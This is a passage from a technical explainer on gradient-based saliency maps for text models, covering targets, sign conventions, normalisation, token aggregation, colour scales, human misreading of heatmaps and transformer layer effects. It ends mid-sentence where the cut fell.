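Logit maps of ordinary image classifiers, which nobody has tampered with, often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that this is because the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. To test this, they trained networks on small photographs with an extra objective that strengthened this hidden model. The logit gradients became more structured and more explanatory, while weakening the hidden model had the opposite effect. The strengthened network was less accurate than the ordinary one (72.2% against 78.0%). If they are right, a logit map partly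 shows what is typical of a class, and not only what led the network to choose that class over the others.

Studies disagree on whether logits or probabilities are the better output to explain. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that the results of gradient-based methods fluctuate considerably between the two, and that explaining logits located the relevant part of an image better. Bastings and colleagues list this choice among the details that can significantly change how well a method performs on text. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, because training optimises them and because one probability captures an input's whole effect on the loss, which would otherwise require the gradients of all the logits. However, they note that methods prone to vanishing gradients may do better with logits.

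A raw logit can therefore work well in a particular model, but the map doesn't show how much of each score is shared by the whole vocabulary. Tests that remove inputs have the same limitation if they track a logit. Deleting A lowers the predicted logit by 3, which would seem to confirm the misleading map. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy in such tests instead.

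### One word rather than another

With a contrastive target, both scores start from the difference between two gradients:

contrastive gradient-L2 = ‖∇z_y − ∇z_f‖

contrastive gradient-times-input = (∇z_y − ∇z_f) · x_i

Subtracting two tokens' logits gives the same target as subtracting their log-probabilities, because the log of the softmax denominator is the same for both tokens and cancels. For gradient-times-input, the heatmap for this target equals one token's heatmap minus the other's. For gradient-L2, the gradients must be subtracted before the norm is taken. For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5, so subtracting their scores gives 0, but the difference between the gradients is (0, 8), which has length 8.

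Yin and Neubig introduced contrastive versions of three methods for language models: gradient-times-input, ablation with a zero vector, and the gradient norm (L1 instead of L2). They tested them in 2022 on GPT-2 and on GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters. Their first test used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which changing one word makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. "Many teenagers were helping themselves" is acceptable, but "Many teenagers were helping herself" is not. The word "teenagers" determines which is correct, so a good map should rank it near the top. Yin and Neubig wrote rules to find the deciding word in each pair automatically. They scored each map by the reciprocal of that word's rank, so first place scores 1 and second place scores 0.5.

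These are the averages over the eleven sets of sentences for which they give full results:

| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1 variant) | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Ablation | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Random scores got 0.57 on both models because many of the sentences are short. The contrast helped on average, but the ordinary gradient maps were barely better than chance, and contrastive gradient-times-input was no better than chance on GPT-Neo.

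In the GPT-2 results, the contrast raised the score for both gradient methods in the same seven sets and lowered it in the other four. In those four, the deciding word almost always comes directly before the predicted one, as "this" does in "this mouse". An ordinary map tends to put its strongest colour on the preceding token whatever the sentence, so it gets these cases right by default. In the other seven sets, the deciding word was at least two tokens away on average. On the sentences like the one about teenagers, the contrast raised the gradient-times-input score from 0.50 to 0.86.

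One weakness of the design is that the rules encode what a grammarian would look at. GPT-2 might get "themselves" right for some other reason, and a faithful map would then score lower for showing that reason.

In their second test, Yin and Neubig measured whether the maps help people predict the model's output. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a text and two candidate words, and chose the one GPT-2 was more likely to have predicted. The pairs were easy to confuse, such as "black" and "green" or "son" and "brother". Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten pairs, for 4,000 judgements in all. Yin and Neubig balanced the sentences so that GPT-2 was right half the time. They left out the gradient norm, partly because it has no sign.

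Students with no map were right 61.4% of the time. With gradient-times-input maps, they were right 64.0% of the time using the ordinary version and 65.6% using the contrastive one. With ablation maps, the figures were 63.1% for ordinary and 64.6% for contrastive. Across both methods, Yin and Neubig estimated that the contrast improved accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, just at the usual threshold of statistical significance. Developers looking for faults care most about sentences where GPT-2 predicted the wrong word, and on those even students with contrastive maps were right only 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

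The stronger argument for contrastive targets is still that, algebraically, they remove whatever the two candidates have in common. But someone has to choose the foil, and that choice changes what the map explains. When Yin and Neubig drew maps for thousands of foils and grouped the similar maps, foils of the same grammatical kind tended to fall in the same group. For the target "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and similar words. The runner-up is a reasonable default foil, but if it is just a different spelling of the same answer, the map will only show which inputs affect the choice of spelling.

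### Labels, losses and a reversed sign

A two-label classifier has only one possible foil, the other label. The gradient of a label's log-probability is the difference between the two logit gradients, multiplied by the probability of the other label. *Components and Features*, the LIT documentation from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team, describes how a user can switch the label being explained, for instance from negative to positive for "this movie was terrible!". If the target is a probability or log-probability, switching labels reverses the signs in the gradient-times-input map but leaves the gradient-L2 map unchanged except for scale. So gradient-L2 cannot show separately what would make that review more positive.

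For language models, Tenney and colleagues published example code that shows which target LIT uses. The code runs the model on the prompt and answer together and computes the cross-entropy loss at each position, which is −log p for the actual next token. It multiplies these losses by a mask that keeps only the output tokens the user selected, then computes gradient-L2 scores with the masked loss as the target.

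The minus sign doesn't change gradient-L2 scores, because a vector and its negative have the same length. It does reverse the sign of gradient-times-input scores, which are dot products with the gradient. A positive score then marks a token that raises the loss and so makes the selected text less likely. In the three-token example, B would score −0.33, although it is the main reason for the prediction.

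The published example computes only gradient-L2, but LIT's gradient-times-input uses the gradients that the model code supplies, so the sign of its scores depends on which target that code differentiates. The documentation leaves that choice to the developer, but it describes a positive score as a positive influence on the prediction, which is correct for a logit or a probability and reversed for a loss. PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool* shows signed scores on a scale from pink to green, so a reversed sign swaps the two colours. A developer can check a map's sign by deleting one strongly coloured token and seeing whether the probability of the answer falls or rises.

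LIT users can also type in an answer that the model did not give and draw the map for it. Tenney and colleagues describe this as moving from why the model predicted something to what would make it predict something else. They call the typed answer contrastive, but its loss compares the typed tokens with the whole vocabulary, whereas the contrastive target defined above compares them with the answer the model gave. To get that second comparison, the developer has to subtract one answer's gradient from the other's.

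### Answers longer than one token

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the natural target for a passage is the sum of its log-probabilities, and its gradient is the sum of the gradients for the separate output tokens. Gradient-times-input follows that sum exactly:

(g_1 + g_2) · x = g_1 · x + g_2 · x

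In this formula g_1 and g_2 are one prompt token's gradients for two output tokens. The map for a sentence is therefore the sum of the maps for its words. Norms obey only an inequality:

‖g_1 + g_2‖ ≤ ‖g_1‖ + ‖g_2‖

LIT's code adds up the losses for the selected output words before it takes the norm of the gradient, so a prompt token's joint gradient-L2 score can be lower than the sum of its scores for the separate words. If the token's gradients for two words are (3, 0) and (0, 4), its separate scores are 3 and 4, but its joint score is 5. If the gradients are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), the joint score is 0 and the token disappears from the map, although each word is sensitive to it. Drawing a map for each output token and adding the norms would keep it visible, but would require a backward pass per output token.

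The sum also weights some output tokens more heavily than others. The gradient of log p shrinks with 1 − p, so a token with a probability near 1 adds almost nothing. The map for a long answer therefore mostly explains the uncertain tokens, which could be central to the answer or just reflect a choice between two phrasings. In the restaurant example, where Gemma wrote that the diner might not like the quiche but that it was "worth trying", a developer could learn more by selecting only the word that determines the recommendation.

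A harder problem is that each part of an answer depends partly on what the model has already written. Tenney and colleagues continued the restaurant example by adding to the prompt the principle that the advice should be clear about dietary restrictions. Gemma then recommended "Not suitable for you". The map for that sentence coloured two passages about equally, the new principle and the analysis that Gemma had just written. The map can't show what in the prompt led to the analysis, because the backward pass treats the tokens of the analysis as fixed input. It follows the prompt's influence through the layers at those positions, but not its influence on which words Gemma wrote there.

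Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, offer a way to follow that influence back to the prompt. Their method, CAGE, first draws a map for every generated token over everything before it, including earlier generated tokens. It sets negative scores to zero and divides each map by its total, so that the scores for each generated token sum to 1. The maps together form a table A, in which each row records where one token's influence comes from. CAGE then adds up the influence along every path:

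Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

A contains the direct influence, A² contains the influence that passes through one intermediate token, and so on. The series ends because each token can influence only later tokens.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, and the model writes an intermediate step and then an answer. The first sentence contributes 0.9 of the influence on the step, and the second contributes 0.1. The step contributes 0.8 of the influence on the answer, and the second sentence contributes the other 0.2 directly. A map of direct influence on the answer gives the first sentence 0 and the second 0.2. CAGE also counts influence through the step, so it gives the first sentence 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the second 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

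Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They scored whole sentences and compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up only the direct scores. In one test, the models solved arithmetic word problems padded with copies of "Unrelated sentence.", and a good map had to spread its scores fairly evenly over the real sentences. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 combinations of model and underlying method, with an average gain of 40%. In a second kind of test, they deleted prompt sentences from the highest-scoring down and tracked how quickly the original output became improbable. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons, usually by a modest margin, across arithmetic problems with all four models and two other tasks with the two 8-billion-parameter models.

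The five underlying methods did not include gradient-L2 or plain gradient-times-input. The closest was integrated gradients. On arithmetic, its share of real sentences with a suitable score rose from 0.55 to 0.64 on the smaller Llama and from 0.38 to 0.41 on the smaller Qwen, but fell slightly on both larger models. The big gains came with methods that replace sentences and rerun the model.

Using CAGE with gradient-times-input would also lose the sign, because CAGE clips negative scores and so discards all evidence against a token. Walker and Ewetz accept this because negative scores made the totals unstable when they passed through several steps. If the target were a loss, clipping would instead discard the supporting tokens and keep the opposing ones. Gradient-L2 has no negative scores to clip, but CAGE's rows would then hold shares of sensitivity, and multiplying those along a path does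 not give contributions.

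## From gradient vectors to token scores and colours

After the backward pass, every token has a gradient with hundreds of coordinates, but a heatmap can give it only one colour. The software turns each vector into a number, rescales the numbers, often merges tokens into words or sentences, and then picks the colours. Any of these steps can change which part of the text stands out, but papers tend not to discuss them. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) write in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that the step from vectors to numbers is "rarely discussed in papers", and that readers often have to check the code to learn whether the scores keep their sign.

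### One number per token

We can also compare recipes with the three-token linear model we used to compare the two scores. Its embeddings are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 2), and its gradients are (0, 3), (1, 1) and (2, 0.5). Multiplying each embedding by its gradient, coordinate by coordinate, gives (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−2, 1).

| Recipe | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the gradient (gradient-L2) | 3 | 1.41 | 2.06 | Token 1 |
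| L1 norm of the gradient | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | Token 1 |
| Mean of the slopes | 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 | Token 1 |
| Dot product (gradient-times-input) | 0 | 2 | −1 | Token 2 |
| L2 norm of the coordinate products | 0 | 1.41 | 2.24 | Token 3 |

The recipes that use only the gradient agree here, but the plain mean can be misleading on real embeddings because positive and negative slopes cancel. For example, a gradient of (3, −3) has a mean of 0 but an L2 norm of 4.24. Averaging the absolute slopes avoids this cancellation and ranks tokens exactly as the L1 norm does, since every token has the same number of coordinates.

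The dot product adds the coordinate products with their signs, so token 3's −2 and 1 sum to −1. The method in the last row squares the products, adds them, and takes the square root. The products can't cancel, so token 3 has the highest score, 2.24.

Confusingly, that last recipe is also called "gradient times input". *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) uses the name this way. The paper's method estimates each token's importance from BERT's attention weights and internal vectors, and the paper evaluates it by how closely its token ranking matches the one from this gradient recipe. On film-review sentiment, the average rank correlation was 0.77, compared with −0.11 for raw attention weights. These figures are only weak evidence of how well GlobEnc would match the dot product, which can rank tokens quite differently and, unlike GlobEnc's scores, can be negative.

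Each coordinate product estimates the effect of setting that coordinate alone to zero. The norm of these products gives the overall size of the separate effects, but removing a token sets all its coordinates to zero together. Removing token 3 raises the target score by exactly 1, as the dot product predicts, while the norm of 2.24 doesn't correspond to a score change from removing a token.

The norm of the products also depends on the choice of axes. Suppose we rotate all the embeddings by 45 degrees and adjust the model's weights so that its output for every text stays the same. Gradient-L2 and the dot product don't change either, but the norms of the products change from 0, 1.41 and 2.24 to 4.24, 2 and 2.57, which moves token 1 from last place to first.

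Madsen and colleagues take a norm of input times gradient too, and get something else again. Like Denil and colleagues, they take the input to be the vocabulary-length vector with a single 1 in it, so the product has only one non-zero coordinate, the dot product g_i · x_i. Any norm of it is just the dot product without its sign. The three tokens would score 0, 2 and 1, and token 2 would come first. Two papers can therefore describe their method as the L2 norm of input times gradient and still disagree about the most important token. (The plain gradient changes as well, because it now has one slope for every vocabulary entry and its norm depends on the whole embedding table.)

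The same ambiguity exists in software. Captum, a widely used attribution library for PyTorch models, has a method called Saliency that returns the absolute value of every slope, without reducing them to one number per token. Its InputXGradient method returns the coordinate products. What the map means depends on how the user then combines these values. Summing the products gives the dot product, and taking their L2 norm gives the score that Modarressi and colleagues used.

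ferret, a library for explaining text classifiers, calls these Captum methods and adds up the coordinates. By default that gives the dot product. If the user switches off multiplication by the input, it gives the L1 norm of the gradient, because Captum has already removed the signs. Captum's own class for language models also adds up the coordinates, but the methods it accepts keep the signs. Switching off the multiplication there gives the plain sum of the slopes, so a token with the gradient (3, −3) would score 0. Interpreto's *Saliency* page, which documents a newer library, cites Simonyan and colleagues for a method that multiplies the gradient by the embedding unless the user turns this off.

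### Putting the scores on a scale

Raw scores have awkward sizes, so most tools divide them by something. The usual divisors are the sum of the scores, the sum of their absolute values, and the largest absolute value. For the same three tokens they give:

| Score | Raw | Divided by the sum | Divided by the sum of absolute values | Divided by the largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-L2 | 3, 1.41, 2.06 | 0.46, 0.22, 0.32 | 0.46, 0.22, 0.32 | 1, 0.47, 0.69 |
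| Gradient-times-input | 0, 2, −1 | 0, 2, −1 | 0, 0.67, −0.33 | 0, 1, −0.5 |
| L2 norm of the products | 0, 1.41, 2.24 | 0, 0.39, 0.61 | 0, 0.39, 0.61 | 0, 0.63, 1 |

Dividing by the plain sum works for unsigned scores but is a bad idea for signed ones. The shares of 2 and −1 in the table at least have the right signs. If the scores were 0, 2 and −1.9, the sum would be 0.1 and the shares would be 0, 20 and −19. If they were 0, 1 and −2, the sum would be −1 and every sign would be reversed. Dividing by the sum of absolute values never reverses a sign, and that sum is zero only when every score is zero.

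A token's share depends on the rest of the prompt. In the linear model, adding a fourth token with a contribution of 6 would leave token 2's contribution at 2 but reduce its share of the absolute total from 0.67 to 0.22. Shares are smaller in longer prompts for the same reason. Ten equally sensitive tokens get 0.1 each, and a thousand get 0.001 each. Comparing shares between models is also unreliable, because a model with logits a hundred times smaller could have exactly the same normalised map.

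The Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) tutorial *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* has a case where this may matter. Gemma had to calculate a snack booth's earnings from a series of solved steps, and it answered $995 instead of $895. The map for the answer spread its colour almost evenly over the numbers in the earlier steps, which contained calculator annotations such as "<<50*3=150>>". With the annotations deleted, the colour was much more concentrated on the numbers that the last step needed, though Gemma still got the sum wrong. The tutorial treats the sharper map as a sign of better focus. But the annotations repeat the numbers in question, so deleting them also leaves fewer tokens to share the colour. Comparing the remaining tokens' raw scores before and after the deletion would help to separate the two explanations.

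A different drawback of dividing by the largest score is that some token always gets the strongest colour, even when all the scores are small. Contributions of 0.02 and −0.01 to a logit of 12 become 1 and −0.5, just as contributions of 2 and −1 do.

Plotting software can exaggerate differences further if it gives the lowest score the lightest colour and the highest score the darkest. Dividing gradient-L2 scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 by the maximum gives 0.98, 0.99 and 1, so the text correctly looks uniformly dark. Rescaling them so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1 gives 0, 0.5 and 1, which makes the third token look decisive. Tenney and colleagues' LIT has an intensity control that increases the contrast of diffuse maps. This makes small differences easier to find, but the reader has to remember that they are small.

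Dividing every score in a set of maps by the same number can keep their colours comparable. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, did this for 150 Wikipedia sentences, using the largest score in the set, 0.405, as the divisor. A sentence with no high scores then looks pale. A shared divisor makes sense only when all the maps use the same model, kind of target and attribution method.

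LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution* guide traces how much each token matters at successive layers of a Llama model. Its example code divides each layer's scores by that layer's maximum, so the colours show which token scores highest at each layer but not whether one layer's scores are larger than another's. Saving the maximums with the map would preserve that information and add very little data.

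### From tokens to words and sentences

A token-by-token map can be hard to read when a prompt has thousands of tokens. LIT lets users group tokens into words, sentences, lines, paragraphs or custom segments. A segment's score is the sum of its token scores.

Summing unsigned scores favours long segments. Suppose one sentence has ten tokens with gradient-L2 scores of 0.2 each, and another has three tokens with scores of 1.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The sums are 2 and 1.5, so the longer sentence gets the darker colour even though none of its tokens stands out.

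The sum of the token scores is the largest first-order change in the target score, per unit of step length, when every token's embedding can take a step of the same length. A longer sentence therefore gets more steps. If the whole sentence has to share one step, the largest change is the square root of the sum of the squared token scores. This is 0.63 for the long sentence and 1.22 for the short one, so the ranking reverses.

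Signed scores raise a different problem because they can cancel when summed. A sentence with gradient-times-input scores of 4 and −3.5 sums to 0.5, so it is coloured paler than a sentence with a single token at 1. That 0.5 is the correct first-order estimate of the effect of setting the whole sentence to zero, but a reader who takes the pale colour to mean that nothing in the sentence matters will miss the two strongest tokens in the text.

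Other libraries merge tokens differently. Interpreto takes the mean by default. Inseq's *aggregation functions*, part of a library for explaining models that generate text, include a rule called "absmax", which keeps the score furthest from zero along with its sign, and this is the default for merging spans of tokens. The three rules pick three different sentences from the same signed scores:

| Token scores in the sentence | Sum | Mean | Furthest from zero |
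|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, ten times | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 4, −3.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |

Merging fragments into words also involves this choice. Tokenizers tend to split rare words into more pieces than common ones, so a sum includes more scores for a rare word. The mean removes that advantage but dilutes a strong score on one fragment, and the absmax rule uses only the fragment whose score has the largest absolute value.

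Length could affect the diagnosis of the restaurant prompt. The strongest line in the three solved examples was the analysis of the onion soup, which has 11 words if the label "Analysis" counts as one. The analysis lines in the other two examples have nine and seven words, and the faulty recommendation just below the soup's analysis has six, so some of the soup line's lead could come from its length. Length can't explain the whole map, because the strongest line overall in the LIT team's tutorial was the seven-word instruction at the top. Dividing each line's score by its number of tokens would be a quick check. If the soup's analysis still led, its length could not be the reason.

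Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments may look more important than their scores imply, and that adding up many tokens may have a similar effect. They consider this a minor problem because, when they used the tool, short segments such as punctuation did not get high scores and the important segments were still easy to spot. The low scores for short segments are weak evidence, since a bias towards length would also produce them.

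### Colour and sign

Unsigned scores need a scale that runs from light to dark, and signed scores need two colours that meet at zero. LIT uses shades of purple for gradient-L2 and a pink-to-green scale for signed scores, with green for positive. Captum's plots for language models run from dark red for negative scores through white to dark blue for positive ones. Captum sets the ends of the scale at plus and minus the largest absolute score, which keeps zero at white, and prints the number in every cell. If the scale ran from the lowest score to the highest instead, white would no longer mark zero, and a weakly positive token could get the colour of a negative one.

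An example in the Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial on classifiers shows how much the sign matters. A small sentiment model labels "a sometimes tedious film" as negative. When "tedious" is replaced with "exciting", the model labels the sentence positive with very high confidence. The swap changes the signed maps substantially but barely changes the gradient-L2 map, so a reader comparing the two gradient-L2 maps would have little reason to suspect that the label had reversed.

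A classifier can be about equally sensitive to the adjective in both sentences, so this is less of a failure than it may seem. The swap also changed both the supplied label and the predicted label from negative to positive. According to PAIR's documentation, LIT explains the label supplied with a sentence and typically falls back to the predicted label, so the target of the explanation changed along with the word. Switching labels can reverse the signs by itself, so part of the difference between the signed maps could come from the new target. To isolate the effect of the word, a developer would have to explain the same label for both sentences.

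Replacing "sometimes" with "often" had little effect on any of the gradient maps, and the model still labelled the film negative. Replacing both words, to give "often exciting", substantially changed all the maps, including the gradient-L2 maps.

In one of the tutorial's example sentences, gradient-times-input coloured every token pink, while the other methods gave the opposite result. The tutorial presents this as poor performance by gradient-times-input, which may be right, but using a loss as the target could also turn a map pink.

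### What readers make of the colours

People can misread a heatmap even when its scores are correct and its colours are sensible. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested how people read heatmaps. They showed each of 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with red shading assigned to the words at random. The workers believed that the shading showed what had mattered to a model judging sentiment. For one word in each sentence, they rated from 1 to 7 how important it had been to the model.

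Random shading is useful here because it breaks any link between the colour and the word. If long words get higher ratings at the same intensity, the cause must be the reader and not the model. Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the roughly 7,500 ratings to estimate the separate effect of each factor. Colour intensity had by far the largest effect, so people did mostly read the map as intended. But several other factors also had significant effects:

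- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. Longer words have a larger coloured area, which probably explains the rise.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Words with strongly positive or negative meanings got higher ratings, as if people were partly reporting what they themselves would have found important.
- A word's rank among the colours in its sentence mattered in addition to its own intensity.
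- Ratings crept upwards over the course of the 150 sentences.

The workers' comments fit these results. One doubted that a full stop could be important and gave it only a 3, although it was coloured red. Others treated very pale shading as no shading, which matters for maps with many small scores.

The effect of rank matters for normalisation. People compare the words within a sentence because they have no fixed idea of what a given shade means, and when a map is rescaled to its own maximum, that is the only comparison they can make.

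Schuff and colleagues repeated the study in German with 25 people and a fact-checking task. Word length, sentence length and the upward drift again had significant effects, although ratings levelled off at about 15 characters, perhaps because German words are longer. Capital letters also raised the ratings. In a third study, 60 people saw real integrated-gradients scores for English reviews, and word length still had an effect.

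The third study also tested two remedies. Adjusting the colours to compensate for the distortions that the statistical model predicted reduced the drift over time. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of word length, because bars have the same width for every word and long words no longer get a larger coloured area. Captum draws a bar chart for its scores over a whole answer, with blue bars for positive scores and red for negative. Bar charts are less practical for a prompt of 2,000 tokens, where a reader needs to see the text in order, but they would suit a short list of the highest-scoring words.

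The shading of adjacent words also affects how important a word looks. Jacovi and colleagues ran a similar study with Wikipedia sentences and confirmed the effect of word length, then tested the effect of neighbours. With random scores, a strongly coloured "New" tended to raise the rating of a moderately coloured "York", because the two form a phrase, while a word looked less important next to a darker, unrelated one. With real scores from a different attribution method, neighbours still mattered, but the effects within phrases came from the word on the right. The evidence is therefore stronger for a neighbour effect than for its direction.

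These participants were all members of the public reading single sentences, and developers may be more careful. But the biases are likely to add to those from merging tokens. For example, a long sentence in a summed gradient-L2 map can look more important both because it has more scores to add up and because it covers more of the screen.

### What the tools compute by default

These choices vary so much that a method's name is a poor guide to what its heatmap shows. For example, ferret's gradient explainer targets label 1 by default, whatever the model predicted. If label 1 means "positive", the heatmap for a negative review shows evidence for the positive label. Captum's gradient class for language models does not accept the plain gradient method, so a user who wants gradient-L2 has to take the norm of the gradients from Captum's general-purpose Saliency method.

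Inseq keeps one score per coordinate until the user or the software merges them. Its "vnorm" function merges them with an L2 norm, which gives gradient-L2 for plain gradients. For gradient-times-input, it gives the unsigned norm of the products instead of the dot product.

| Tool and method | From vector to number | Scaling and merging |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, Grad L2 Norm | L2 norm of the gradient | Normalised to between 0 and 1 for classifiers; prompt maps merge tokens into words by summing |
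| LIT, Grad · Input | Dot product, signed | Normalised to between −1 and 1 for classifiers; prompt maps merge tokens into words by summing |
| Captum, Saliency | None: absolute slope for each coordinate | None |
| Captum, InputXGradient | None: product for each coordinate | None |
| Captum, language-model class with gradient times activation | Sum of the products, signed | Raw scores; the token plot scales colours to the largest absolute score |
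| Inseq, gradient methods | Separate merging step; "vnorm" takes the L2 norm | Merges spans by keeping the score furthest from zero |
| ferret, Gradient (x Input) | Dot product, signed | Raw scores for each token |
| Interpreto, Saliency | Multiplies by the embedding before reducing | Merges tokens into words by the mean |

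## Why contributions fail to add up in a transformer, and the repairs

Even when the software computes the dot product correctly and leaves it unscaled, a transformer's gradient-times-input scores rarely sum to the target score. The earlier proof that the scores sum to the target in a ReLU network without constant terms requires the output to double when the input doubles. Some operations in a transformer instead leave their output unchanged when their input doubles, and others quadruple it. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions relates this scaling behaviour to the sum of the scores.

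Suppose that multiplying the whole input by any positive number a multiplies the output by a to the power k:

s(ax) = a^k s(x)

Differentiating as in the ReLU proof gives:

g_1 · x_1 + g_2 · x_2 + … + g_n · x_n = k s(x)

| Operation | Output when the input doubles | k | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layers and ReLU units without constants | Doubles | 1 | s |
| Normalisation | Stays the same | 0 | 0 |
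| Product of two linear terms | Quadruples | 2 | 2s |

A transformer uses all three. Layer normalisation takes the vector at one position, subtracts the mean of its coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the numbers in a steady range. (Llama uses a simpler version, RMSNorm, that only divides.) Attention moves information between positions. It multiplies a "query" vector at the receiving position by a "key" vector at each position it can attend to, turns the results into weights with softmax, and adds up "value" vectors using those weights. The gated layers in Llama and Gemma transform a vector in two ways and multiply the results together. Softmax has no fixed k, so the theorem doesn't give an exact total for a whole transformer, but it shows where the total goes wrong.

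### Normalisation cancels the score

Suppose a model has one token, whose embedding is (3, 4), and a normalisation that divides the embedding by its length to give (0.6, 0.8). If the target score s is ten times the second normalised coordinate, s is 8. The gradient of s with respect to the embedding is (−0.96, 0.72), and its dot product with (3, 4) is −2.88 + 2.88 = 0. The token produces the entire target score, yet its gradient-times-input score is zero. Its gradient-L2 score is 1.2, because changing the embedding's direction changes s even though changing its length does not.

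Real normalisation layers add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is not quite complete. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out how much survives:

sum of scores at the layer's input = (1 − Var / (ε + Var)) × sum of scores at its output

Var is the variance of the numbers that the layer normalises together, which in a language model are the coordinates of one token's vector. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, the factor is about 0.00001, so scores that sum to 12 above the layer sum to about 0.00012 below it. With a variance of 0.01, the factor is about 0.001. It would be one half if ε were as large as the variance, but ε is normally tiny.

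### What this does to BERT

BERT adds up three vectors for each token: one for the word, one for its position and one for the segment of text it belongs to. It normalises the sum before the first layer, and nothing bypasses this step. Write e_i for the sum at token i. If e_i becomes a times as long and the other tokens stay the same, the normalisation removes the factor and the target score doesn't change. Euler's theorem therefore applies with k = 0 to each token separately:

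g_i · e_i ≈ 0

Every token gets a gradient-times-input score close to zero, whatever its importance. In the angle formula from earlier, the gradient is at right angles to the embedding. Gradient-L2 doesn't depend on that angle, so it can still be large.

The result is different if the software multiplies the gradient by the word's vector alone. In the example, suppose that (3, 4) is the sum of a word vector (3, 1) and a position vector (0, 3). The word then scores −2.16 and the position scores 2.16. These scores have to cancel, so a word's score in BERT is always (apart from the effect of ε) the negative of the combined score of its position and segment vectors. That is hard to interpret as the word's contribution. The software can also use the input after the first normalisation, where the near-zero result doesn't apply, so "gradient-times-input on BERT" can mean three quite different maps.

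This may explain an odd result from the experiment in which Bastings and colleagues planted telltale tokens. For BERT, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline found the tokens with the same precision, to two decimals, in all nine test settings, and the tokens' average depth in the ranking differed by at most one place. The two methods should differ, because integrated gradients collects gradients along the path from zero to the actual input.

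If, however, the software scaled the full sums e_i towards zero, the normalisation would undo the scaling, and BERT's output would stay almost constant along the path. The gradients would change only by a factor common to all tokens, so both methods would rank the tokens in the same order. This is an inference that Bastings and colleagues do not report, but another of their results fits it. Explaining BERT's probability gave the same figures as explaining its logit with the zero baseline, but different figures with a mask token as the baseline, as it normally should when the probability changes along the path.

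The explanation is unsettled for two reasons. First, the paper describes x_i as the "input word embedding" but doesn't specify whether it includes the position and segment vectors. If x_i excludes them, the output should change along the path, and the match is still unexplained. Second, if the explanation is right, the scores would be so small that in 32-bit arithmetic they would be mostly rounding error, which we wouldn't expect to agree between two methods. Settling the question would require rerunning the experiment with each version of the embedding.

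Layer normalisation also makes the mean of a token's gradient useless as a score. Because it subtracts the mean of the token's vector, adding the same number to every coordinate does not change the output. The gradient's coordinates must therefore sum to zero, so their mean is zero. This holds for BERT even if the software takes the gradient with respect to the word vector alone. It would explain the poor results Bastings and colleagues got on BERT when they reduced each gradient to its mean.

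### Why decoders differ

GPT-2 and Llama are decoders, models that generate text from left to right, and they normalise in a different place. Each layer normalises a copy of the vector, computes something from the copy, and adds the result to the original. This running sum is the residual stream. The token embedding enters it without being normalised first, so a longer embedding makes up more of the sum.

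The scores are therefore not all close to zero, but they can be misleading in a new way. For example, a decoder might have one token, with embedding (1, 0), and one layer. The layer normalises a copy of the embedding, rotates it by 90 degrees to get (0, 1), and adds the result to the stream, which becomes (1, 1). A final normalisation divides the stream by its length, and the target score is the second coordinate of the result, about 0.71.

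The token's gradient-times-input score is −0.35. The layer works from a normalised copy of the embedding, so lengthening the embedding doesn't change what the layer adds, but makes that addition a smaller share of the final vector. The score is therefore negative even though all the evidence for the output came from this token.

The same competition occurs in full-sized decoders. If ε is negligible and a final normalisation comes just before the logits, the token scores sum to the negative of the total gradient-times-input score for everything the layers write into the residual stream. The token scores therefore have a negative total when the layers' additions favour the predicted token on balance.

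### Products count twice

Gradient times input double-counts an input that feeds both factors of a product. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example in which one input, X = 3, supplies both a query and a key. The query is 4 × 3 = 12, the key is 5 × 3 = 15, and their product is 180. The slope of the product with respect to X is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, so gradient times input gives 360. Setting X to zero would lower the product by only 180. Gradient times input counts the 180 twice, once through the query with the key held fixed and once through the key with the query held fixed.

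If two different tokens supply the factors, removing either one removes the whole 180, so 180 is the correct estimate of the effect of ablating each token. The two scores still sum to 360. Individual scores can therefore be correct even when their sum is too large, and a method that forces the sum to be right may have to make the individual scores wrong.

Attention mixes both situations. Ali and colleagues analyse a head whose output at position j is the weighted sum y_j of the vectors x_i it draws on. They find that:

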